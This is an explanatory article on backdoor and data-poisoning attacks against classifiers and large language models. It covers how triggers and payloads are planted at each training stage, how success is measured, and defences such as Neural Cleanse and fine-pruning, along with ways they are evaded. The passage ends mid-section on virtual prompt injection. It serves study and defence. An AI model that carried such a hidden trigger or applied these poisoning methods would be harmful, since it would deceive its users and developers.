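# Backdoor attacks on large language models: how they differ from backdoors in classifiers, and what scale changes

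## What a backdoor is and where an attacker can plant one

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input has a feature chosen by an attacker. In a simple example from *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026), an attacker wants a language model to refuse every request containing a certain phrase. The attacker writes some training examples that pair requests containing the phrase with a stock refusal, and slips them into the data a developer uses to fine-tune (further train) the model. The finished model answers ordinary questions normally but refuses any request containing the phrase.

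The phrase is the trigger and the refusal is the payload. A trigger can also be a topic, a date, a writing style or a kind of file path, and a payload can also be a wrong label, help with a harmful request, or a command that the model runs on someone's computer. Testers who do not know the trigger are very unlikely to find it by chance. Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that a language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about fifty thousand, and that a trigger can be several tokens long. There are more than a hundred trillion possible combinations of just three tokens.

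Research on backdoors in neural networks grew quickly with work on image classifiers, notably the BadNets attack of 2017. A large language model differs from a classifier in ways that matter to an attacker. It writes open-ended text, it is trained in several stages on data from different suppliers, and most of its users never retrain it.

### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks resemble backdoors, and the names often get mixed up. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Data poisoning can create a backdoor, but it can also make a model worse for everybody or change its answers on a few chosen inputs, with no trigger in either case. An attacker with access to the model's weights can also create a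 backdoor without poisoned data, by altering the weights directly.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker modifies after training so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker has to find a weakness that training left by accident, whereas someone who plants a backdoor creates the weakness and already knows how to trigger it. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user employs to get around the restrictions on what a model will produce. In a prompt injection, untrusted text ends up in the same prompt as instructions from a more trusted party, and the model follows the untrusted text. The injection is indirect if the text arrives through a document the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that the goal of a prompt injection can be a jailbreak or something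 else, such as stealing data.

These attacks can be combined with a backdoor. The payload may be a jailbreak, so that anyone who knows the trigger gets harmful answers from a model that otherwise refuses to give them. An injected document may also contain the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small command-line agents, which are models whose output runs as commands in a terminal. The trigger was a rare string placed in a chat message or log excerpt attached to a harmless task.

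*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides a backdoor attack into an injection phase, in which the adversary compromises the model, and an activation phase, in which the adversary supplies a triggered input. The attacker does not always have to supply the trigger, however. One trigger that Hu and colleagues used consists of file paths containing a company's name, which the victim's own requests include during ordinary work.

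### The definition as a formula

An attacker who controls training looks for parameters that do two jobs at once:

$$\theta_p=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x\oplus\tau),\,y_b\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $f_\theta(x)$ for its output on the input $x$, and $y$ for the correct output. The trigger is $\tau$, the input with the trigger added is $x\oplus\tau$, and the payload is $y_b$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output is from the desired one. For a language model it is the sum of $-\log P$ over the tokens of the desired text, so it is low when the model gives that text a high probability. The first term preserves normal behaviour on clean pairs, and the second trains the model to produce the payload when the trigger is present. The weight $\lambda$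 sets the balance between them, and setting $\lambda=0$ leaves only ordinary training.

*A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition for text classification, with the two terms weighted equally. The version with $\lambda$ comes from *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to attacks that train only a small set of added parameters.

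When an attacker only supplies data, the victim runs this optimisation unknowingly. In the set-up of Muhamed and colleagues, the attacker supplies $k$ poisoned examples and the victim trains on them together with $n$ clean ones, without knowing that any are poisoned. The victim minimises the average loss over all $n+k$ examples, which is the formula above with $\lambda=k/n$, up to a constant factor. The victim's own training therefore plants the backdoor, even though the attacker does not control the model, the clean data or the training algorithm.

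Adding clean data makes $\lambda$ smaller but does not by itself rule out a backdoor. With 250 poisoned examples among 25,000 clean ones, $\lambda$ is 0.01, and it falls to 0.0001 if the clean set grows a hundredfold. Even then, clean examples that never contain the trigger do not contradict the poisoned ones, so a model with enough capacity can reduce both terms together. Whether it learns the backdoor then depends on whether training gets that far, which the formula does not determine.

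The attacker also chooses what the poisoned examples contain. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B in three backdoor settings, holding the clean data, the trigger, the payload and the number of poisoned examples fixed. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%, depending only on which examples they picked from the pool. Testing with randomly chosen poisoned examples can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

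### Entry points, from pretraining to the prompt

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer trains the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it scraped from the public web, so an attacker may only need to publish pages that the scraper collects. Hu and colleagues assume such an attacker, who can add documents that make up at most 0.1% of the corpus and knows nothing about the model's architecture, its tokenizer or the format of its later conversations. However, any later training might weaken the backdoor.

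Those later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations so that it learns to behave as an assistant. The examples come from public instruction sets, paid workers and users' own interactions, so an attacker has to be one of these suppliers or compromise one. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who write such data, but adds that researchers have studied how practical this is less thoroughly than they have for poisoning the web.

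In preference training, the next stage, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The developer can train the model on these comparisons directly, or use them to train a reward model that learns to score answers as the human judges would and then guides reinforcement learning. An annotator, or anyone else who can change the comparisons, could mark the harmful answer as better whenever the trigger is present. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack of this type by Rando and Tramèr, in which a single trigger word in the prompt brought out harmful behaviour.

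Many developers add a further round of reinforcement learning in which a program, rather than a human judge, checks the answers, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running the code that the model wrote. Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor at this stage by poisoning only the training prompts, without changing the checking program. They added 200 poisoned prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, an average of about 2%. Each one combined a checkable problem with a harmful request so that a model that refused the request also lost the reward for the problem. Llama-3-8B, trained this way on mathematics, gave harmful answers to 75.7% of triggered test prompts, compared with 10.7% for the same model trained on the clean problems alone. An attacker at this stage needs a way to add prompts to the problem set, which is easiest if the developer downloads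 a public one.

At release, the attacker targets files instead of training data. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) assumes an attacker who can edit the model's parameters directly before deployment and needs only a few sample prompts to calibrate the change. In *Unreal Thinking* (2026), the attacker cannot alter the original model, but publishes an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users attach to an openly released model, and advertises it as an upgrade. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) assumes even less access. It places the backdoor in the template that comes with a model and arranges messages into the format the model expects. The attacker takes no part in training and needs no access to the running system, but does need users to download the altered file.

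The last entry point is the prompt. Liu and colleagues count some attacks as backdoors even though they leave the weights unchanged. The attacker places examples containing the trigger among the worked examples in a prompt, and the model picks up the rule through in-context learning, which means doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt. The attacker needs control over what goes into the prompt, and the effect disappears when the poisoned examples are removed.

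An insider may be able to plant a backdoor at more than one of these points. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list a type of attacker with privileged access to data stores, model versions and deployment settings.

### Measuring a backdoor

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(x\oplus\tau)\ \text{shows the payload}\big]$$

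$T$ is a set of test inputs kept out of training, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the payload appears and 0 otherwise. This is trivial to check for a classifier, whose payload is a label, but free text needs a rule for deciding whether the payload appears. Hu and colleagues search the output for the attacker's command, while Souly and colleagues have another language model judge whether an answer complies with a harmful request.

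Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs on which the model behaves as it should. Khilar's backdoored models keep it at about 0.88, the same as before the attack. An attack that ruined it would fail in practice because the model's owner would notice. Papers define the term differently, however. Khilar counts correct answers to factual questions. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues train a model to switch from English to German when it sees the trigger, and they count the untriggered outputs that do not switch. That measure does not show how capable the model is, even when it is near 100%.

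Near-trigger accuracy measures how precise the backdoor is. Souly and colleagues give the model a string that resembles the trigger and measure how often the model does not produce the payload. Liu and colleagues report the reverse, a false trigger rate, and their results show why clean accuracy cannot replace it. When Mistral-7B classified tweets, two attacks both left clean accuracy at 93% and had success rates of 99.5% and 100%. False triggers set off the first backdoor in 4% of cases and the second in every case, which makes the second much easier to discover by accident.

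A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce the payload on one attempt and not on the next. Hu and colleagues therefore draw 32 outputs per prompt and report two figures. Pass@1 is the average share of outputs that contain the payload, and pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 outputs contains it. In their largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, the file-path trigger reached 50.9% on pass@1 and 92.7% on pass@32, while the rare string reached 1.8% and 10.5%.

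They prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent in wide use, but Pass@1 is the number to compare with success rates from studies that draw one output per prompt. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of producing the payload on each draw, Pass@32 would be about 44%. The measured 10.5% is far lower, so the payload must be concentrated on some prompts, or in some of the three training runs behind the average, and nearly absent from the rest.

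### Poisoning rate and poison count

The amount of poison an attacker uses can be measured as a rate or a count. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training data at a given stage, and the poison count is the number of poisoned examples or documents. For a single dataset, either can be calculated from the other. But larger models are normally trained on larger datasets, and the same poison count is a lower poisoning rate in a larger dataset.

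The usual guide to that growth is compute-optimal training. The computation needed to train a language model rises roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to balance model size against the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues worked out the best balance in 2022, and their work led to the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Vassilev and colleagues cite the Hoffmann group's estimate that a model of 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, or about 21 per parameter.

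Souly and colleagues trained models on this rule, using poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens. The table applies that average to their smallest and largest models.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal corpus | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Poisoning rate with 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

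An attacker who must reach a fixed poisoning rate has to write almost 22 times as many documents for the larger model. If a fixed count is enough, the attacker writes the same number for both models, and the larger corpus offers more places to hide them. The main comparison by Hu and colleagues does not separate these two possibilities, because they trained all three model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with the same rate and count, changing only the number of parameters. Souly and colleagues held the count fixed while the corpus grew with the model, and found that 250 documents were enough at every size they trained.

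## Backdoors in classifiers, 2017 to 2021

A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list. Most early research on neural-network backdoors dealt with classifiers, first for images and then for text. This research produced the standard attack and the first defences.

### The BadNets attack

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays a company to train a network. The user specifies the architecture (the number, size and type of the layers), receives the trained weights, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on a private set of test images. A dishonest company could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the user would notice the extra parts. The company therefore has to put the backdoor in the weights of the architecture the user specified.

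Ordinary training produces such weights if the attacker changes the data:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a few bright pixels in one corner of the image, and a target label.
2. The attacker copies some of the training images and stamps the trigger on each copy.
3. The attacker gives the copies the target label and adds them to the training set.
4. The attacker trains the network on the whole set in the usual way.

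The stamped copies show all kinds of objects, and only the trigger distinguishes them from the correctly labelled images. The network therefore learns to associate the trigger with the target label.

Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Using a single bright pixel as the trigger, they tested all 90 pairs of a source digit and a different target digit. In the worst case, the network missed the attacker's label on 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network. In another version, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up, which worked on more than 99% of triggered images. The attack still succeeded when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set, or at least 6,000 images.

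They then poisoned a traffic-sign detector trained on 8,612 American images, which sorts signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a sticky note. Depending on the picture, the network classified 90.3% to 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% without the attack. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

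### Poisoning with a handful of images

An attacker who runs the training has no reason to limit the amount of poisoned data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, such as an employee who can secretly add a few images to a dataset but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. They attacked a face-recognition system trained on around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The attacker wants the system to mistake him for a particular person, such as someone whose face unlocks a door.

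| Trigger | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular photograph of a face | 5 | 0.0008% | 100% |
| A pair of purple sunglasses | 57 | 0.01% | about 90% |
| A random pattern blended into the image | 115 | 0.02% | 97.4% |

The first attack needs only five poisoned images because the backdoor only has to work for one photograph. The attacker adds slight random noise to five copies of the photograph and labels them as the target person. In each of ten trials, the trained system recognised the photograph and 20 new noisy copies of it as the target. The backdoor does not make the system recognise other faces as the target.

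The other two triggers work on anybody's face, so the network has to learn the trigger separately from the face. To blend a pattern $k$ into an image $x$, the attacker computes

$$x'=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the pattern shows. The strength can differ between training and use. For the result in the table, the poisoned training images had $\alpha=0.2$, at which people hardly notice the random pattern, and the test images had $\alpha=0.5$. With test images at $\alpha=0.1$, the same backdoor succeeded only 1.8% of the time.

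The choice of trigger also made a large difference. When Chen, Liu and colleagues faintly blended purple sunglasses into 57 training images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. With a large pair of black-framed reading glasses and the same number of images, it succeeded only 7.25% of the time. The reading glasses needed about ten times as many images, possibly because they cover less of the area around the eyes.

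The poisoning rates in the table make the poison look scarcer than it was during training. Some people had far more photographs than others, so the researchers balanced the data by drawing 90 images per person in each pass. The poisoned images were therefore drawn from a pool that otherwise held only the target person's own photographs. The average person had about 470 photographs, so 57 poisoned images would make up roughly a tenth of the images with the target's label. Pretraining on a large body of text has no labels to balance in this way, so a rate of 0.01% there is a much smaller dose than the same rate here.

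None of this noticeably affected clean accuracy, which was 97.83% without the attack and at least 97.5% with the sunglasses and single-photograph attacks. Two simple checks of the training data also failed. Counting the images per label did not reveal the poison because the counts were already very uneven. Discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average image removed none of the poison in either of the two attacks it was tested on.

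### What the classifier setting assumes

In these experiments the model has one fixed task, and its user can collect clean examples to test it. The possible outputs form a known list, with three entries for traffic signs, ten for digits and 1,283 for faces. The payload is one entry on that list, usually the same one for every triggered input. The training set is small enough for one party to hold all of it, run it through the network and look at individual examples. The early defences used these facts in different ways.

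### Neural Cleanse: a search through the labels

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) checks each label as a possible backdoor target, without needing to know the trigger. Suppose a single patch, pasted onto every image, has to make a digit classifier read them all as 4s. If the classifier is clean, the patch must be large enough to override the shapes of the nine other digits. If it has a backdoor that targets 4, a patch the size of the trigger is enough. A label that needs an unusually small patch is therefore suspicious.

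The defender needs the model's weights and some clean images. For each label $t$, an optimiser searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\mu\sum_{i,j}m_{ij}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is small when the patched images all receive the label $t$, and the second is small when the patch covers little of the image. The search adjusts the weight $\mu$ to keep the patch working on more than 99% of the images. The final size of the mask, $s_t$, is the score for label $t$.

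The defender then has one score per label and has to decide whether any is abnormally low. Wang and colleagues measure how far each score is from the median, and divide by the typical distance:

$$\text{anomaly index of } t=\frac{|s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances $|s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)|$. The constant 1.4826 scales it to match the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. A label is suspect if its index is above 2 and its score is below the median.

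MNIST has ten labels, so the defender runs ten searches, one per label. Wang and colleagues planted a white square of 16 pixels as the trigger, and the search for the target label recovered a patch of size 12. In the table below, the 12 is their result. The other nine scores and the choice of 4 as the target are invented to show the calculation.

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
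| Patch size | 60 | 75 | 55 | 63 | 12 | 58 | 66 | 52 | 48 | 70 |
| Distance from the median (59) | 1 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 11 |

The median of the distances is 7, and multiplying by 1.4826 gives about 10.4. Label 4 has an index of 47/10.4, or 4.5, so the defender flags it. Label 8 has the next smallest patch, but its index is only 1.1. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the smallest working patch for label 4 had been 40 pixels, the index would have been 1.8 and the model would have passed.

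In the tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The method wrongly flagged 23 of the face-recognition model's 1,283 labels. Searching all the labels took 5.2 hours, or 14.6 seconds per label. Wang and colleagues cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones.

The recovered patch can also help remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training images (all of them for one small dataset), stamped the patch on a fifth of that sample, kept the correct labels, and trained the model on the sample for one pass. This lowered the attack success rate to 6.7% or less in every model, including a drop from 99.9% to 0.6% on MNIST. Training on clean images alone, which gave the model no examples of the patch with a correct label, left the rate above 93% in the four models with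 BadNets-style backdoors.

An attacker who knows about the search can try to evade it with a larger trigger, which needs a larger patch, as in the example. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues could detect only triggers that covered up to 18% of the image. An attacker can also backdoor several labels so that none stands out, and the outlier test worked only when at most three of the ten digits were backdoored. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes two attacks on a ten-class image dataset that kept the highest index at 1.65 and 0.81, so the method classified both models as clean.

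The search also assumes that the trigger works on inputs of every class. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse caught triggers of that kind but missed backdoors that convert only one source class into one target class. Wang and colleagues had suggested searching each pair of classes separately, and this worked in a test on MNIST. MNIST's ten labels make only 90 pairs, but the 1,283 faces make about 1.6 million, which would take roughly nine months to search at the same speed. Wang and colleagues proposed a divide-and-conquer method to shorten the search but did not evaluate it.

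### Activation clustering and fine-pruning

A defender who has the training set can search it for poisoned examples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to do this using the activations (the outputs of the neurons) in the last hidden layer. These differ between clean and poisoned images that receive the same label, because the network relies on different features to classify them. It classifies a real speed-limit sign by its appearance, but it classifies a poisoned stop sign as a speed-limit sign based on the features of a stop sign plus the trigger.

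The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records these activations for every training example, and sorts them by label. A clustering algorithm then splits each label's examples into two groups. A label with no poisoned examples splits into groups of fairly similar size, at worst 70 to 30, while a label with 15% poisoned examples usually splits 85 to 15. The defender can also retrain without the suspect group and check how the new network classifies it. The new network classifies poisoned stop signs as stop signs, despite their false labels.

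With 10% poison on MNIST, the method separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It reached 100% on traffic signs and on film reviews. In all these tests, at least 10% of the target label's examples were poisoned. Five poisoned photographs among several hundred would be much harder to separate with an algorithm that always makes two groups. The method also can't help someone who downloads a finished model without its training data.

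Fine-pruning needs only the model and some clean test data. Gu and colleagues had noticed neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, therefore run clean inputs through the network, rank the neurons by average activation, and remove the least active ones until accuracy begins to fall. This disabled three earlier attacks, on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition. The researchers then designed a stronger attack that makes the backdoor use the same neurons as normal behaviour, and pruning alone failed against it. Their final defence follows pruning with a short round of training on clean data. In some cases it reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues applied it to a German traffic-sign model, the model's accuracy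 dropped rapidly.

### Poisoned encoders for text classifiers

By 2020, developers rarely trained a text classifier from scratch. They downloaded a pretrained encoder, a network such as Google's BERT that has already learned to turn text into useful numerical representations, and fine-tuned it on labelled examples of their own task. An attacker could publish a poisoned encoder, but the backdoor would have to persist through the user's fine-tuning, which changes the encoder's weights and is outside the attacker's control.

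Gu and colleagues had tried a version of this with images. They took their backdoored network for American traffic signs and adapted it to Swedish signs, as a downstream user might. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean images correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. A network adapted from one without a backdoor did only 2.5 points worse on triggered images than on clean ones. The experiment retrained only the last layers, however, so the earlier layers, which contained the trigger-detecting neurons, stayed the same. Fine-tuning an encoder like BERT usually changes all the weights.

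Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, designed an attack for this harder case. The attacker wants weights that contain a working backdoor after the user has finished:

$$\theta_p=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_P\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

$\mathrm{FT}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the user's fine-tuning, and the poisoning loss $\mathcal{L}_P$ is low when the model gives triggered inputs the target label. Solving this exactly would mean simulating the whole fine-tuning run for every candidate set of weights. Kurita and colleagues look at a single fine-tuning step instead. A step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights against the gradient of the user's loss $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$, and it changes the poisoning loss by approximately

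$$-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive, and the user's training even strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, the poisoning loss rises and the backdoor weakens. The attacker therefore adds a penalty that applies only in the second case:

$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)+\rho\,\max\big(0,\,-\nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

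The weight $\rho$ sets how much the penalty counts. To estimate the user's gradient, the attacker needs either the user's own dataset, if it is public, or a substitute from a similar task.

A second technique applies only to text. An encoder stores a vector, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that almost never appears in the user's data, so Kurita and colleagues use rare words as triggers. Before the poisoning begins, they replace each trigger word's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that strongly suggest the target label, such as words of praise if the label is "positive review".

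They tested the attack on BERT by fine-tuning the poisoned encoder on clean data for three tasks. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning. "Plain poisoning" means training on triggered examples without either technique.

| Task | Data the attacker had | Plain poisoning | Both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | The user's dataset | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | A different set of film reviews | 14.5% | 100% |
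| Toxic language | The user's dataset | 99.2% | 100% |
| Toxic language | A different set of comments | 74.2% | 96.7% |
| Spam | The user's dataset | 97.1% | 57.8% |

The techniques helped most when the attacker had to guess what the user's data looked like. In the second row, plain poisoning also cut clean accuracy to 83.1%, while the full attack kept it at 92.2%, close to the 92.9% of an unpoisoned model. On spam, plain poisoning had a higher attack success rate, but it lowered the filter's F1 score, which combines missed spam with false alarms, to 41 out of 100, compared with 99 for a clean filter. The full attack kept the score at 98.8 but succeeded on little more than half of the triggered emails. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the spam in this dataset is too obvious for a few inserted words to outweigh.

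The attack's success also depended on the user's training settings. When the researchers raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and used smaller batches, the success rate on sentiment classification fell from 100% to 63.1% when the attack used the user's dataset, and to between 50% and 56% when it used substitutes. With these settings, the success rate was 50.5% for the gradient penalty alone and 38.6% for the embedding replacement alone. More aggressive fine-tuning is a partial defence, but it also lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned model by two points.

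Kurita and colleagues also proposed a check that resembles the label search. The defender inserts each word of the vocabulary in turn into sample texts and measures how often that word flips the label. A rare word that flips nearly everything is probably a trigger. This exposed the triggers in the sentiment and toxicity models, but they were harder to pick out in the spam model, where the attack was weaker. The check tries one word at a time, and the researchers expected that multi-word triggers would require better methods.

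### What fails when the output is free text

A model that writes text has no list of labels to search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has about $10^{94}$ possible answers that are 20 tokens long. A defender could guess a few likely payloads and search for a trigger for each, but would miss any payload not on the list. The outlier test would also be less reliable, because it needs a set of comparable targets that are mostly clean. Finding a trigger for even a single target is harder, because an optimiser can change a pixel's value gradually but has to choose between whole words.

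The payload may also vary with the input. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests produces a different answer to each request, so the desired answer in the second term of the attacker's formula must be a function of the input, $y_b(x)$.

Activation clustering sorts training examples by label before comparing them, but ordinary text has no labels. Few users of a large model can see its training data anyway. Fine-pruning could still be used, but it needs clean inputs that cover the model's normal uses. A few thousand images are enough for a digit classifier. A general-purpose model may have neurons that are inactive on any test set of practical size because they handle an uncommon language or a specialised subject. The defender could remove those neurons along with the backdoor, or instead of it.

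Some of the attacker's methods also depend on the classifier setting. Kurita and colleagues assume that the user will fine-tune the encoder for a task the attacker can predict, and they build the trigger's embedding from words associated with one label. Most users of a large language model don't fine-tune it, although the developer still post-trains it. The basic method of BadNets is easier to apply to these models, with a piece of text such as a stock refusal replacing the label.

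## Backdoors in models that write text, from 2021

The first attacks on text generators had narrow aims. Schuster and colleagues poisoned code-completion tools in 2021, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed in 2022 how an attacker could slant a model's output for propaganda. Developers then adopted instruction tuning, supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. It produces a single model that translates, summarises, writes code and holds conversations, so one backdoor can affect all of these tasks.

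The payload can be a refusal, a harmful answer, a biased answer about one topic, a line of insecure code or gibberish. Unless the payload is a fixed text, the poisoned examples have to demonstrate a behaviour, and the model has to generalise it to new requests.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that open-ended questions have no correct label to compare an answer with. A grader therefore has to judge whether an answer is slanted or harmful.

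The success rate then depends on the grader's rule. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, search answers for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and define the attack success rate as one minus the refusal rate, so gibberish counts as a successful jailbreak. They also use a classifier that judges whether an answer is harmful.

A high success rate also means little if the model behaves the same way without a backdoor. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried five poisoning attacks on four chat models. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 83% of triggered requests before poisoning and 89% on average afterward. On LLaMA-2-13B, the same attacks raised the rate from 16% to 90%.

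### Poisoned instruction data

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who can slip between 50 and 500 examples into the training data but has no access to the model. The attacker wants the model to treat any text that mentions a chosen name as positive, even in tasks the attacker never poisoned.

They fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half on sentiment and half on toxic language. They poisoned five of the datasets, using a film character's name as the trigger. To test the backdoor, they inserted the name into negative texts from 13 other classification tasks and counted how often the models classified those texts as positive.

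To choose effective poison, they reasoned from a much simpler model, which adds up one weight per word or phrase to get the probability $P(x)$ that a text $x$ is positive. If the trigger appears $x_T$ times in a text labelled positive, the gradient of the loss for the trigger's weight $w_T$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_T}=-x_T\,\big(1-P(x)\big)$$

Training therefore raises the trigger's weight most when the trigger appears many times and the rest of the text looks negative. Wan and colleagues scored candidate texts on both properties, using an existing language model to estimate $P(x)$, and chose the highest-scoring texts. Randomly chosen texts worked better than these on sentiment tasks, but only about half as well on toxicity tasks.

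With 100 negative texts mislabelled as positive, or about 2% of the training set, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the test texts. The attack also worked with correctly labelled examples, which a human reviewer would have no reason to reject. These were mildly positive texts that a model tends to misread as negative. With 100 of them, the model misclassified 55.6% of the test texts, and with 400 it misclassified 77.6%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

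The payload in that experiment was still a label. In a second one, Wan and colleagues tried to break every kind of task, including summarising and writing titles. They poisoned examples in part of a collection of 756 training tasks, replacing the correct answer in each with the trigger phrase itself. On 119 new tasks, the models often produced a single character or nothing instead of repeating the phrase. Their answers averaged two characters, while correct answers averaged 28. The attack disabled the model for texts containing the trigger but gave the attacker little control over what it wrote.

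Spreading the poison over more tasks made the attack much stronger. When Wan and colleagues put all the poisoned examples into two tasks, scores on triggered inputs fell by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for a model without poison. When they spread the same number of examples over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

Model size had opposite effects in the two experiments. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) highlights the finding that larger models were easier to poison. This was true of the positive slant, where the 3-billion-parameter model's misclassification rate was more than double the smallest model's. In the gibberish attack, however, the largest model lost fewer points (25) than the smallest (37).

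Wan and colleagues also found that models learn the poison more slowly than ordinary data, so poisoned examples still have a high loss early in training. Discarding the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss after two passes through the training data removed half the poison. A model retrained on the rest misclassified 35.2% of the test texts, and its ordinary accuracy fell by three points.

### Virtual prompt injection

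Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, gave the attacker much finer control. The attacker describes a trigger scenario in words, such as "discussing Joe Biden", and writes an extra instruction, the virtual prompt, such as one to describe him negatively. If $\mathcal{X}_t$ is the set of requests that fit the scenario and $p$ is the virtual prompt, the backdoored model $M$ should behave as follows:

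$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{response to } x\oplus p & \text{if } x\in\mathcal{X}_t\\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker has one language model write varied requests that fit the scenario, and a more capable "teacher" model answers them with the virtual prompt attached. The attacker then deletes the virtual prompt and keeps the original requests with the slanted answers, so the prompt appears in neither the training data nor the user's request. A model trained on these pairs has to infer the missing instruction.

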